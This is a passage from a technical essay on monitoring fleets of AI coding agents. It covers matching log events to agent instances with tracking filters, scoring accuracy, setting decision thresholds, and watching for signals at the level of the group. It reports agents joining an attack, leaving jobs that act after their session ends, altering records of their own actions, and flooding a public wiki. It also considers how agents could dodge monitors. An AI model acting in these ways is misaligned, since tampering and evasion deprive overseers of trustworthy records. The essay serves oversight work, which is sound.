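This would help when one agent merges two other agents' drafts into a single edit, because the tracker could assign the edit to all three agents instead of only one. It still couldn't determine how much each agent contributed, which is a causal question.

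Treating the deletion as a merged event would be confusing, because one instance wrote the command and another sent it. When text might have come from a shared file, the tracker should use the wording as evidence only of who wrote it.

Khan and colleagues had a physical version of this problem when one ant carried another into the nest and their tracker recorded the pair as a single ant. They suggested adding a variable to detect carrying. The equivalent for agents would be a record of whether an instance wrote a script or only ran it.

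#### Events without a running agent

An agent can also leave behind a script that acts later. METR found that agents in the July 2026 incident had set up automatic steps that sent information to other agents after the agent that created the steps had stopped running. A tracker that matches events only to running instances will assign such an event to the wrong one. A simple remedy is to give each scheduled job its own track, linked to the instance that created it.

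### Agents start and stop in batches

Kropfreiter and colleagues use a model in which the number of new targets at each step follows a Poisson distribution and each existing target has a fixed probability of surviving to the next step. These assumptions suit aircraft that enter a radar's range one at a time.

Suppose the operator starts 40 instances at once every 20 minutes, an average of two a minute. Under a Poisson distribution with a mean of two, the probability of 40 starts in one minute is less than 1 in $10^{36}$. A tracker with this model will tend to avoid creating 40 new tracks, even if it has to assign the new instances' events to instances that were already running.

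Endings cause a slower error. Say each instance has a 1% chance of stopping in any minute, and a running instance produces an event in 30% of minutes. After a track goes quiet, the tracker takes ten minutes to calculate that the instance is more likely to have stopped than paused. If 40 instances stop together, the tracker has 40 quiet tracks for most of that time, and it can wrongly assign other instances' events to any of them. METR found that a large fraction of two batches of agents ended at the same point, although the batches had started at different times, and it did not know why.

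The tracking literature has models of *spawning*, in which an existing target produces new ones, and of division, in which one target becomes several. Vo and colleagues explain that their framework can also record ancestry. A spawning model fits an orchestrator and its workers well. If the tracker detects that an orchestrator has split a job into 40 tasks, it can assign a higher probability to 40 new agents starting in the next minute. The model is less useful for batches started by a timer or a human, because the log may show no parent.

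Knowing where targets enter also helps. In a second test by Khan and colleagues, ants could come and go only through a hole in the centre of an artificial nest. Their tracker looked for new ants near the hole and gave an ant at the hole a high probability of leaving. Over 10,000 frames it made 21 errors, compared with 236 for a less efficient way of sampling the same model. Most of the 21 were wrong counts, partly because the tracker recorded ants as having left when they stood in the entrance for several seconds.

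The launcher corresponds to that hole. If every instance has to start through it, the operator can give the tracker an exact list of starts and stops, so the tracker doesn't need to estimate them. A pause is still ambiguous, like an ant in the entrance, unless the software around the model also records when it suspends and resumes an instance.

### Identity does not always persist

In the standard model, a target keeps the same label for its whole life. Vo and colleagues build this into the mathematics with a *labelled random finite set*. A random finite set is a set in which both the members and their number are uncertain. Each member here is a pair:

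$$X = \{(x_1, \ell_1), (x_2, \ell_2), \dots, (x_n, \ell_n)\}$$

Each pair consists of a target's current state and a label that no other target may share. A common choice of label is $\ell = (s, \iota)$, where $s$ is the time the target appeared and $\iota$ is a number that distinguishes targets that appeared at the same time. A target's track consists of all the pairs with its label.

Early filters based on random sets left out the labels, so they could estimate how many targets there were and where they were, but couldn't follow any of them. Labels also distinguish instances in a fleet that are in an identical state, which would otherwise count as one because a set can't contain the same element twice. With an extension to the standard model of movement, labels also allow a gap in a track, so an instance that pauses for an hour can return as the same instance. *Multiple Extended Target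 Tracking with Labelled Random Finite Sets* (2015) combines labels with the extended targets described earlier.

If someone copies instance 112 at 13:40 and both versions keep running, the operator must decide which of them, if either, inherits the label. The operator could keep the label on the original process and give the copy a new one, or give both new labels. The filter works under either rule, and no measurement can show that one rule is correct. This problem rarely arises with physical targets, because nobody can make an exact copy of an aircraft in flight.

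Resets and handovers are also hard to detect from events alone:

- If an instance returns to step 40 and repeats steps 41 to 60, the log contains two similar sets of events. The tracker might conclude that two agents did the same work, or that one agent did it twice.
- If a session hands its task to a new one through notes, the work continues so smoothly that the tracker will probably extend the old track. An investigator could then wrongly assume that the new session knew everything the old one did.

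A lineage record solves most of this problem because the filter never has to determine which agent inherits a label. For past events without such a record, the operator can only choose a rule for assigning labels and state which rule they used.

### Behaviour can change at once

An aircraft can't reverse direction between two radar sweeps, so its last position and speed narrow down a lot where it will be next. How much they do so depends on the kind of target. Li gives the example of an entity that was in Shanghai an hour ago. An aeroplane that had been heading west would now be somewhere around Wuhan, but an alien that can move instantly could be anywhere in the universe.

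When an agent has a stable task, its recent actions help somewhat to predict its next one, but a new instruction can make them a much poorer guide. An instance that has edited invoice tests for an hour can switch to working on the database in one step because a user, an orchestrator or a shared note told it to. METR reports that in the July 2026 incident, hundreds of agents left other work to join the attack after one agent posted a working method.

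When an agent changes its behaviour, the tracker usually loses it. The new behaviour falls outside the gate, so the tracker discards the correct match and assigns the event to another instance that was already doing similar work. Many tracks fail at once when many agents change together.

Khan and colleagues suggest *switching models* for ants, whose behaviour before and after a meeting can be quite different. A switching model has several modes of behaviour and a probability of moving between them. In the simplest version, with a probability $s$ of a new assignment at each step:

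$$P(\text{next event}) = (1-s)\,P(\text{next event} \mid \text{old task}) + s\,P(\text{next event} \mid \text{new task})$$

Suppose instance 41, under its old task, had a 1 in 10,000 chance of sending a command to the billing database next. If 2% of steps bring a new assignment and 5% of new assignments begin with a command to that database, the probability rises to about 1 in 900. Instance 41 might then pass a gate that would otherwise exclude it.

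But the same adjustment also applies to the other 199 instances, so the tracker excludes fewer wrong candidates and each match becomes less certain, even though the probabilities are more accurate. The model's designers must also specify which new tasks are likely, and the model will miss a change to any task they leave out.

Logging the instructions avoids much of this trade-off. If the log records that instance 41 received a message about the database at 14:05, the tracker can widen the gate for that instance at that time and leave the other gates unchanged. This works less well if the instruction was one of many sentences in a shared file, because the log may show that the agent read the file without showing which sentence changed its plans.

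### Agents affect what the log contains

Each target in the standard model has some probability $P_D$ of being detected. This can depend on the target's state, so the model can account for a hill that hides low-flying aircraft. False alarms are random and independent of the targets. Together, these assumptions make a missing detection usable as evidence. If an action by instance 41 would leave a record 99% of the time, the lack of a record is strong evidence that it did nothing.

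Agents can break this link unintentionally. An instance that puts 50 commands in one script may leave one log line, while an instance that runs them separately leaves 50. Reads served from a cache may leave none. These gaps are fairly predictable, so the operator can estimate a separate detection probability for each route and use it in the standard model.

Deliberate gaps are much harder to handle. METR found that some agents in the July 2026 incident had altered parts of the records of their own actions. The alterations it found were small tests, but it could not rule out having missed others.

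The possibility that an agent removed a record from its own transcript weakens the transcript as evidence. Suppose 12 instances are equally likely to have sent the deletion command, and instance 41's transcript has no record of it. If the sender's transcript would lack the command only 1% of the time, the probability that instance 41 sent it falls from 8% to about 0.1%. If the sender would remove the record half the time, the probability falls only to about 4%. The operator rarely knows which rate is right, and an agent's past good behavior may not help, because the agent may have had no reason to hide anything until now.

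False entries mislead for a similar reason. Ordinary false alarms fall in random places, and many match no target well. But when an agent puts another agent's handle or ticket number in a message, the false clue matches one particular instance very well, and the tracker will count it as strong evidence.

A more elaborate model of the agent's choices would need data on what agents do when they are trying to avoid notice, which a compromised log lacks. The agent might also change its behaviour once it learned how the monitor worked. Records that the agents don't control are a better remedy, because the agents have much less influence over what those records omit.

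### Ranking the failures

Li's distinction between *uncertain* and *unobservable* quantities is useful for deciding where to spend effort. A car with an inaccurate speedometer has an uncertain speed, and better measurements or a better model can reduce the uncertainty. If a car has no motion sensor at all, its speed is unobservable, and no method of calculation can recover it. This table ranks the failures from the easiest to repair to the hardest:

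| Failure | What helps most | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One instance produces many events | extended-target model; connection numbers | little, if the log groups events |
| Behaviour changes at once | switching model; log of instructions | changes with no recorded instruction |
| Agents influence one another | model that includes shared files | influence through unrecorded reads |
| Agents start and stop in batches | the launcher's list | instances started some other way |
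| Near-copies are indistinguishable | a credential for each instance | past events without labels |
| Agents are copied, reset or replaced | new labels with recorded parents | the choice of who inherits |
| Agents affect the record | logs outside their control | actions that no such log covers |

Better models can handle most of the first two failures and part of the third. Their probabilities will often be less decisive than a simple tracker's, but closer to the truth. An operator who wants to try tracking filters should start with these models, and should use the variance formula for correlated runs before treating any rise in incidents as significant.

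Fixing the next three failures requires better labels. When agents are near-copies with the same task, it can be impossible to infer from the data which one sent an unlabelled event. In that case, months of extra data and a more sophisticated filter would not help, but a reliable identifier in the log would show which agent sent it. An operator with limited time should therefore give each agent its own credentials before building a tracker.

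Even then, a tracker cannot discover which of two exact copies is the original agent, because that depends on how the operator defines the original. If an agent kept an action out of every reliable record, some instance did perform it, but the operator has no evidence that could show which one.

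## Checking how often the matches are right

A tracker calculates the probability of each match from assumptions that a fleet often violates. To find out how often the matches are wrong, the operator has to compare some of them with the truth. The three practical ways to do this each produce a biased error rate.

### Three tests and their biases

The easiest test is to hide labels that the operator already has. If the repository records a separate identity for each agent, the operator can remove those identities from a week of events, run the tracker and check its matches against them.

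However, labelled events may be easier to match than unlabelled ones. METR had a similar problem when it estimated the times of agents' actions from nearby actions with known times. To test these estimates, it hid each of about 139,000 known times in turn, and the median error was only about 12 seconds. But known times tended to cluster, so most of the hidden ones had close neighbours, and METR warns that estimates may be off by hours where known times are sparse. In the coding fleet, a tracker could do well on repository events, which come with descriptions and file names, and badly on bare database commands.

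A small test can also make matching look much more accurate than it is. *Estimating the Performance of Entity Resolution Algorithms* (Binette, York and colleagues, 2022) studied PatentsView, a website that identifies which patents belong to the same inventor. In one experiment, only 52% of the pairs of records that an algorithm linked belonged together, but tests on small samples of inventors usually put the figure close to 100%, and never below 80%. A small random sample leaves out most people with similar names, so the algorithm has few chances to confuse them.

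The tracker's error rate could rise sharply with the number of agent instances. If each wrong instance has an independent 1% chance of fitting an event better than the true author does, the tracker is wrong about 9% of the time with 10 instances and 86% of the time with 200. The test therefore has to keep all 200 instances as candidates, even if the operator hides the labels of only a few events.

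The operator can also plant events. For example, they could have instance 41 create and delete a scratch table through `fleet-svc`, and keep a private record that instance 41 did it. Planted events can cover cases that are rare in labelled records, such as destructive commands. However, a planted command interrupts the instance's normal work, which could make it unusually hard to match, or unusually easy if wording from the test instruction ends up in the log. An agent might also recognise the test and act differently. A few dozen planted events are weak evidence of accuracy, because a tracker with a 5% error rate would still get 60 out of 60 right about one time in twenty.

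The last option is to sample past attributions and check them by hand against transcripts and other logs, much as METR and Redwood Research traced a sample of messages from the July 2026 incident. Checkers can bias the results by leaning towards the existing answer. PatentsView's staff started from the algorithm's answer, removed patents that looked wrong and searched for missing ones. If they found no error, they assumed the answer was correct, so Binette and colleagues warn that their estimates might be slightly optimistic. Two checkers working independently on the same 100 inventors produced precision estimates of 88% and 87%, but both could have had this bias. An operator can reduce it by not telling the checker which instance the tracker chose.

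The checker will also be unable to match some events with confidence, and dropping them leaves only the easier ones in the sample. If 80 of 100 sampled matches are right, 5 are wrong and 15 remain unclear, the error rate in the sample is between 5% and 20%, and the operator should report that range.

*How to Evaluate Entity Resolution Systems* (Binette, Baek and colleagues, 2024) recommends labelling all the records that belong to one entity instead of sampled pairs of records. For a fleet of agents, this means picking an instance and reconstructing all of its events, which also reveals any that the tracker wrongly attributed to other instances.

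### Four measures from object tracking

The simplest measure is the number of identity switches. A switch occurs when the tracker puts an agent's event in a different track from that agent's previous event.

*MOTA* (multiple object tracking accuracy), which Bernardin and Stiefelhagen (2008), in *Evaluating Multiple Object Tracking Performance*, introduced, combines switches with two other errors:

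$$\mathrm{MOTA} = 1 - \frac{FN + FP + IDSW}{N}$$

$FN$ is the number of events from the fleet's agents that the tracker didn't put in any track. $FP$ is the number of events that the tracker put in a track but no agent in the fleet produced. $IDSW$ is the number of switches, and $N$ is the number of events that the agents produced. A switch counts once, and the events after it count as correct.

*IDF1* measures how long the tracker has the identity right. The evaluator pairs each agent with at most one track, choosing the pairs that agree on the most events. $IDTP$ is the number of events on which the pairs agree, $IDFN$ is the number of other events by the agents, and $IDFP$ is the number of other events in the tracks:

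$$\mathrm{IDF1} = \frac{2\,IDTP}{2\,IDTP + IDFP + IDFN}$$

Ristani, Solera and colleagues (2016) proposed this measure in *Performance Measures and a Data Set for Multi-Target, Multi-Camera Tracking* and illustrated it with the example of tracking a suspect through an airport. One tracker loses the suspect at the security checkpoint and never recovers, so it makes only one identity switch but has the right identity 67% of the time. Another switches between two identities seven times but has the right one 83% of the time. Airport security would probably prefer the second tracker, despite its extra switches.

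*HOTA* (higher order tracking accuracy), from Luiten, Ošep and colleagues (2020), in *HOTA*, scores each tracked event $c$ by how well its agent and its track overlap:

$$A(c) = \frac{TPA(c)}{TPA(c) + FNA(c) + FPA(c)} \qquad \mathrm{HOTA} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_c A(c)}{TP + FN + FP}}$$

$TPA(c)$ counts the events with the same agent and the same track as $c$, including $c$. $FNA(c)$ counts the agent's events that are not in that track, and $FPA(c)$ counts the track's events that do not belong to that agent. $TP$ is the number of agents' events that the tracker put in any track. For video, HOTA also averages over how precisely the tracker located each object, which has no equivalent in a log.

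Now suppose two agents perform 100 actions each, and the tracker swaps their labels halfway through. There are two switches in 200 events, so MOTA is $1 - 2/200 = 99\%$. But each track agrees with its agent on only 50 events, so IDF1 is $200/(200+100+100) = 50\%$. For HOTA, every event has $A(c) = 50/(50+50+50) = 1/3$, and the square root of that is 58%. The table adds two other mistakes that the tracker could make with the same events:

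| Mistake | Switches | MOTA | IDF1 | HOTA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| labels swapped halfway, for good | 2 | 99% | 50% | 58% |
| labels swapped for one event each, then corrected | 4 | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| all 200 events in one track | 0 | 100% | 50% | 71% |

MOTA ranks these in almost the opposite order to what an investigator would want. Luiten and colleagues point out that it penalises a tracker for correcting itself and does not penalise a track that covers two agents. The second flaw is worse in logs than in video, where a track can't cover two people in the same frame. If each log line counts as its own scan, a tracker that puts 100 events from each of the 200 coding agents into one track called `fleet-svc` gets a MOTA of 100% but an IDF1 of 0.5%.

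MOTA also rises when the log records more events for the same activity, because the same number of switches is divided by a larger number of events. Luiten and colleagues give an example in which a tracker that makes one switch scores 0.90 at 4 video frames per second and 0.99 at 40.

Bernardin and Stiefelhagen reasonably argue for counting a switch only once, because otherwise the penalty for a single swap depends on when it happens. In the example, a swap after 10 events per agent would give an IDF1 of 90% instead of 50%, although the tracker made the same mistake. An engineer debugging the tracker wants to know how many mistakes it made, so the number of switches is more useful to them than IDF1.

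To stop a live agent, the operator needs the right label at that moment, not a later correction. *Online HOTA*, a variant by Luiten and colleagues, suits this because it scores each event using only the record up to that point. It gives 77% for the halfway swap, because the swap no longer lowers the scores of the first 100 events, which came before it. The operator should calculate it from the labels the tracker gave at the time of each event.

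IDF1 on the finished tracks is better for blaming an agent afterwards, because the accusation may depend on everything in the agent's track. However, IDF1 pairs tracks with instances in whatever way gives the tracker the highest score. If the tracker labelled all of instance 41's events "42" and all of instance 42's events "41", IDF1 would still be 100%, but every accusation against either instance would be wrong. Before blaming anyone, the operator should therefore score each track against the instance on its label.

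### Coverage and correctness

A tracker that can leave events unassigned needs two scores. *Coverage* is the share of events to which it assigns an author, and *correctness* is the share of those assignments that are right. Suppose it assigns an author to 600 of 1,000 events and gets 570 right. Its coverage is 60% and its correctness is 95%. If it must also assign the other 400 events and gets half of them right, coverage rises to 100%, but correctness falls to 77% and the number of wrong assignments rises from 30 to 230.

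Coverage and correctness are each easy to improve at the expense of the other, so neither is very informative alone. The operator can calculate coverage from the log, but needs one of the three tests to estimate correctness. The events with no identified author will include many of the actions by near-copies, and possibly those of an agent that tampered with its records, so they aren't a random sample. Both scores are therefore worth reporting separately for destructive commands, which are too rare to affect the totals much.

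### Calibration and exact duplicates

Probabilities are *calibrated* if they match how often the tracker is right. As *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching* (2025) explains, pairs of records with a confidence of 0.5 to 0.6 should be real matches 50% to 60% of the time. To check this, the operator sorts test matches into bands by their stated probability. A common summary is the *expected calibration error*:

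$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,|r_b - p_b|$$

Here $n_b$ of the $n$ matches are in band $b$, $r_b$ is the share of them that are right, and $p_b$ is their average stated probability. The *maximum calibration error* is the largest gap between $r_b$ and $p_b$ in any band.

The 94% probability that instance 41 deleted the table may come from counting one coincidence twice, so calibration would be a good check on it. If test matches with a stated probability of about 94% are right only 80% of the time, the operator should use 80% instead.

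An average can still hide serious errors about *exact duplicates*, meaning instances with the same model, instructions and task. Duplicates do occur in practice, and METR found that some agents in the July 2026 incident teamed up with theirs. Suppose a tracker gives each of 1,000 test matches a 94% probability of being right. It gets 891 right out of the 900 events by agents with distinct tasks, but only 50 right out of the 100 events by pairs of duplicates, which is no better than guessing between the two. Overall it is right 94.1% of the time, so both calibration errors are close to zero.

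The operator should report results for duplicates separately, next to the accuracy that guessing would give. An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing for pairs, but it is five times the 10% that guessing would give for groups of ten.

### When to act on a match

How certain the operator needs to be depends on what each mistake would cost. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states the general principle, which is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. Let $p$ be the probability that the match is right, $C_{FP}$ the cost of a wrong accusation and $C_{FN}$ the cost of a miss. If correct decisions cost nothing, acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$ and not acting has an expected cost of $p\,C_{FN}$. The operator should act when

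$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

If a wrong suspension does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 9, the threshold for suspending an instance is 10%. Suppose one of nine instances is running a destructive job and each is equally likely to be the one, so each has a probability of 11%. Suspending all nine means eight wrong suspensions, for 8 units of harm, while leaving them alone does 9. With 12 equally likely instances, suspending them all would do 11 units of harm, more than the miss.

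Blaming an instance in an incident report, with an engineer's name attached, requires more confidence than suspending it. If a wrong accusation is 99 times as bad as a miss, the threshold for blame is 99%. A 94% match to instance 41 would then justify suspending it but not blaming it.

The harm counted for a miss includes only what acting could still prevent. The billing table is already gone, and suspending instance 41 would leave script 0093 in the repository, so suspending it might do little good. The harm from an error also varies between instances. Suspending an agent halfway through moving a database, for example, could do a lot of damage. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) notes that each case can have its own threshold.

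*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) criticizes fixed thresholds because they fail when the probabilities are badly calibrated and because they force a decision in every case. Human review helps with the second problem. If an engineer can reliably settle the question, review is worthwhile whenever it has a lower expected loss than either acting or not acting. The rule also assumes that the event was harmful, although misconduct detectors produce false alarms of their own.

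### When "one of these five" is the right answer

If five duplicates each have a probability of about 19%, naming the one with 19.2% would be misleading. *Conformal prediction* offers a principled way to name a group instead. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) applies it to re-identifying people, and a fleet operator could use the same steps:

1. Take $n$ test events with known authors.
2. Give each one a score for how poorly its true author fits, such as 1 minus the tracker's probability for that author.
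3. To be right with probability $1-\alpha$, set the cutoff at the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest score.
4. For a new event, list every instance whose score is at or below the cutoff.

With 99 test events and a target of 90%, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the list contains every instance with a probability of at least 15%. All five duplicates would be on it. For an event with a 94% match to instance 41, the list would contain only that instance.

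The list contains the true author at least 90% of the time even if the tracker's probabilities are badly calibrated, though poor probabilities can make the list very long. This guarantee requires the new event to be *exchangeable* with the test events, which roughly means it could just as easily have been one of them. An agent that changes its behaviour to avoid the monitor breaks this condition. The 90% is also an average over all events, so the list could miss the true author much more often for one kind of event, such as deletions.

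The true author may not be among the candidates. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) tested lists of possible identities for photographs of faces, where each list was meant to have an 80% chance of including the right person. The standard method fell short of that target when the reference sample was small, because many of the test photographs then showed people who were not in it. A version that allowed for new identities met the target. The same problem arises in a fleet when someone starts an instance without the launcher, so the operator needs "none of these" as a possible answer.

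A list of five instances is enough when the operator can treat all five alike. The operator can read all five transcripts, or suspend all five instances if missing the responsible one would do more harm than wrongly suspending the other four. If one engineer started all five, the list also identifies the owner. It doesn't justify penalising a particular instance, because choosing the top name on the list would be wrong about four times in five.

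## Monitoring the whole group of agents

If five copies of an agent are equally likely to have sent a command, the operator can't tell which one sent it but knows that one of the five did, and that is often all the operator needs to know. To find out whether the fleet is overloading a database, for example, the operator needs only the total number of requests. Some harms also come from the combined actions of several agents, so even perfect labels on each action would not explain them.

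### Counting without identifying

Radar engineers have a tracker that only counts, the *probability hypothesis density* (PHD) filter. Instead of a track for each target, it keeps one density $D(x)$ over all the states that a target could be in, such as positions on a map. The density over any region $S$ adds up to the expected number of targets there:

$$E[N(S)] = \int_S D(x)\,dx$$

Sidenbladh, in *Multi-Target Particle Filtering for the Probability Hypothesis Density*, used such a filter to follow a changing number of vehicles in rough terrain from the reports of human observers. Because the filter keeps no record of identity, it never has to match a report to a vehicle. At each time step, it does the following:

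1. It moves the density forward according to a model of movement, removes a share for targets that may have left, and adds some for new arrivals.
2. It adds one target for each measurement, spread over the states that could have produced it.
3. It keeps part of the old density for targets that the observers may have missed.

Sidenbladh's version assumes that there are no false reports. With $m$ measurements and a probability $p_{\text{miss}}$ of missing a target, the expected number of targets becomes

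$$n_{\text{after}} = m + p_{\text{miss}}\, n_{\text{before}}$$

Suppose the operator of the coding fleet expects 10 instances to be using the billing database. Each has a 40% chance of opening no connection in a five-minute window, so the operator expects 4 to open none. If 6 connections arrive, the estimated number of instances using the database stays at $6 + 4 = 10$. If 40 arrive, it rises to $40 + 4 = 44$.

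As in standard tracking, each target may produce only one measurement at a time, so a single instance that retried forty times would also give an estimate of 44. Counting distinct processes or containers is better where the log records them. *Kernel-Based Ensemble Gaussian Mixture Probability Hypothesis Density Filter* (2025) also lists the assumption that targets move independently, but violating it affects a count less than a track. The expected total is the sum of each instance's probability of being present, even if the instances influence one another. Dependence mostly affects how much the true number can differ from the estimate, as in the earlier calculation for correlated incidents.

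An operator with a reliable list of running instances may not need the filter at all. A table of counts by activity and resource gives the same kind of information:

| Activity | Resource | Usual number of instances | 14:05 to 14:10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| editing code | repository | 140 | 110 |
| running tests | test servers | 50 | 46 |
| reading records | billing database | 10 | 4 |
| creating or deleting tables | billing database | 0 | 40 |

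The table can't show which forty instances are in the last row. According to *Multi-Target Tracking in Distributed Sensor Networks using Particle PHD Filters* (2015), the filter needs a separate association step to produce continuous tracks, and that step brings back the whole matching problem.

Investigators have had to count agents this way in a real incident. Between May and July 2026, agents from an OpenAI evaluation wrote thousands of pages into a public wiki for German-speaking software developers. The wiki's archive contains 3,103 user names, but the agents made up names freely, and the 14,591 saved edits came from 14,277 different network addresses. Lütje (2026), in *The Mechanics of a Swarm*, found a better clue. The test environment had given each episode (one run of the evaluation) a random fictitious date, and many agents put that date in their names. If $n$ episodes each draw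 one of $N = 365$ dates at random, the expected number of different dates is

$$E[D] = N\left[1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{N}\right)^n\right]$$

Lütje counted 332 different dates, which implies about 876 episodes. This estimate assumes the dates were evenly distributed, and other methods gave totals from roughly 800 to 1,400. So there were probably two to four times as many names as episodes.

### Signals at the level of the group

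If each of the 200 coding agents reads 50 customer records a day, no single agent looks unusual, but together they read 10,000. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that operators miss such patterns when separate teams monitor separate agents, and gives the example of 45 customer service agents divided among three monitoring systems.

A sudden change in load is the easiest group signal to measure. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that a spike in messages may mean agents are stuck in a loop of replies, slow messages may point to one overloaded agent, and unexpected costs often come from repeated retries. But load is a poor guide to how many agents are involved. In the wiki's busiest hour, one runaway loop made 1,769 of the 2,350 edits by copying four lines onto 293 pages. Load can also rise too late to help. The deletion at 14:07:03 was a single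 command, so a load monitor would have detected only the forty attempts to repair it.

A more specific signal is many agents using a resource that they normally leave alone. During the wiki incident, the three most edited pages were the welcome, start and test pages. The welcome page received 2,327 edits under 342 names and grew to about 7 megabytes. If agents hardly ever touch a page or table, even three using it at once may be worth checking, whereas many agents using the fleet's notes file at once is normal.

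New paths of communication are harder to define. If the operator raises an alarm whenever two instances interact for the first time, every newly started instance will trigger several alarms. Listing paths by role and service is more practical. The alarm would then go off the first time any coding agent leaves text in the software package store, for example. The alarm also has to be fast. On the wiki, the agents' first coordination page received its first request 17 seconds after it was created.

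Identical errors at the same time suggest a common cause, such as a broken service, a change to shared instructions or a weakness in the model. If the errors appear in one instance after another, they may be spreading through messages or files. Repetition does not make a claim more reliable. Lütje found that one sentence, about an event that never happened, appeared sixteen times under eleven names on a single wiki page.

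For any of these signals, the operator has to decide how big a change should raise an alarm. A *control chart*, a method from factory quality control, takes the average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of past values and raises an alarm outside the range

$$\mu \pm k\sigma$$

where $k$ is often 3. The operator should measure $\sigma$ from the fleet's own history instead of deriving it from a formula for independent agents. The measured value already includes whatever correlation there was in the past.

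*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) reports tests of two versions of a control chart on a simulated group of five agents that learned from one another. With limits fixed at the start, ordinary learning set off repeated alarms. Recalculating the limits from the latest 200 steps avoided this, but the limits then also adjusted to slow deterioration. This second chart clearly detected the change when one agent gradually stopped giving real answers over about 10 steps, but when the same change took 800 steps, the readings stayed mostly within the limits. Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off. An operator can at least use different limits for different signals. Moving limits suit load, which changes with the work, and a fixed limit suits deleted production tables, where the normal number is always zero.

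Counts from service logs may also become more important as a complement to monitors that read each agent's actions and reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

### Outcomes that no single record explains

Sometimes a group of agents does badly even though every agent makes a reasonable choice and no single agent's record appears to contain a mistake. In an experiment from *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents with identical prompts had to choose between two services without seeing one another's choices. Service A could complete six jobs and service B two. The agents all knew that A had recently worked. When all nine chose A, they completed six jobs and left B idle, although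 eight were possible. If each had chosen A with 81% probability, the group would have completed 7.3 jobs on average.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams of nine, made up of a manager and eight coders that all ran on the same Claude model. In one task, they had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000, which was impossible to do together. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught. In the other task, the agents built a news recommender, and the safety score was the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each combination of model and set-up about 30 times. The table shows how many percentage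 points lower the teams scored than single agents:

| Model | Sepsis | News recommender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |

The most capable model, Mythos Preview, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other, so testing a single agent gives little information about how a team of its copies will behave.

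Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent in a run had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing sepsis cases, and tried to fix it. Single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average, but only 4 points higher after adjusting for these three behaviours. The evidence for this explanation is weaker for the recommender, where the same adjustment accounted for 16% of the gap and the effect was not statistically significant. Even the sepsis result does not prove the explanation, because the experimenters observed these behaviours rather than assigning them at random.

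A coder's transcript might show a finished module and nothing wrong. But nobody tested the whole program, and a monitor can find that failure only by checking whether any agent tested it. Group chat and mutual review did not reliably solve the problem. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change any file, and have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. Similarly, no instance in the coding fleet was responsible for checking that the billing table was really unused.

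The agents in those teams had a common goal, whereas *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied teams of agents that each worked for a different user. It compared these teams with a single coordinator that served every user, in 77 scenarios across four environments. In one environment, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams whose agents could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 12% with Sonnet 5, while the coordinators achieved 64% and 32%. Without messages, the teams achieved 7% and 2%.

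Many of the agents in the larger teams did nothing. With Sonnet 5, 66% of agents acted at least once in teams of four, compared with 10% in teams of sixteen, although the larger teams also had different scenarios. A monitor that looks for harmful actions will find nothing in an idle agent's log, so idle agents are worth counting too.

In the environment most like the coding fleet, four users wanted to merge a queue of code changes before a deadline. Teams merged 81% (Opus 5) and 78% (Sonnet 5) of the value of the best feasible plan, compared with 92% and 93% for the coordinators. The teams did worse partly because they rarely put the most valuable changes first. In a simulated clinic, each caller had their own agent, and the facts about some urgent patients arrived over several calls. Opus 5 teams booked 70% of these patients in time while also rebooking anyone displaced, and the coordinator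 did so for 85%. For 80% of the patients the teams missed, at least one agent had every relevant fact by the end.

Teams don't have to do worse than a coordinator, since the Opus 5 teams given stricter booking instructions succeeded in 95% of cases across all the clinic scenarios, compared with 84% for a coordinator without those instructions. An operator can therefore treat a gap between what the group completed and what its budget or capacity allowed as a sign of a problem. Reid and colleagues describe a related failure in which agents gradually adapt to one another until their shared terms and assumptions no longer match the facts, with no initial error for an investigator to find.

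### The interaction graph

An *interaction graph* represents agents as nodes and their contacts as links. It can show how separate records fit together. For the deleted table, the important path is:

instance 17 → notes file → instance 112 → script 0093 → instance 41 → billing table

A graph of messages alone would omit this path, because the three instances influenced one another through files. The operator should therefore include files as nodes. This also keeps the graph small, since a notes file that all 200 instances use adds only 200 links, while linking every pair of instances would add 19,900.

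The links should include the logged times and file versions, because an action can only influence what happens after it. Instance 17 edited the notes at 13:31:20. If instance 112 had read them only at 13:30, the edit could not have led to script 0093 along that path. With these details, the operator can trace backwards from the deleted table to possible causes and forwards from the false note to every other instance that read it.

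Researchers also use such graphs to find harmful agents automatically. *SAIGuard* (2026) compares its own method with six others, including PREM, which looks for agents that differ from their neighbours. This could work badly on copies of one model, because if 199 instances believe the false note and one doubts it, PREM could flag the doubter.

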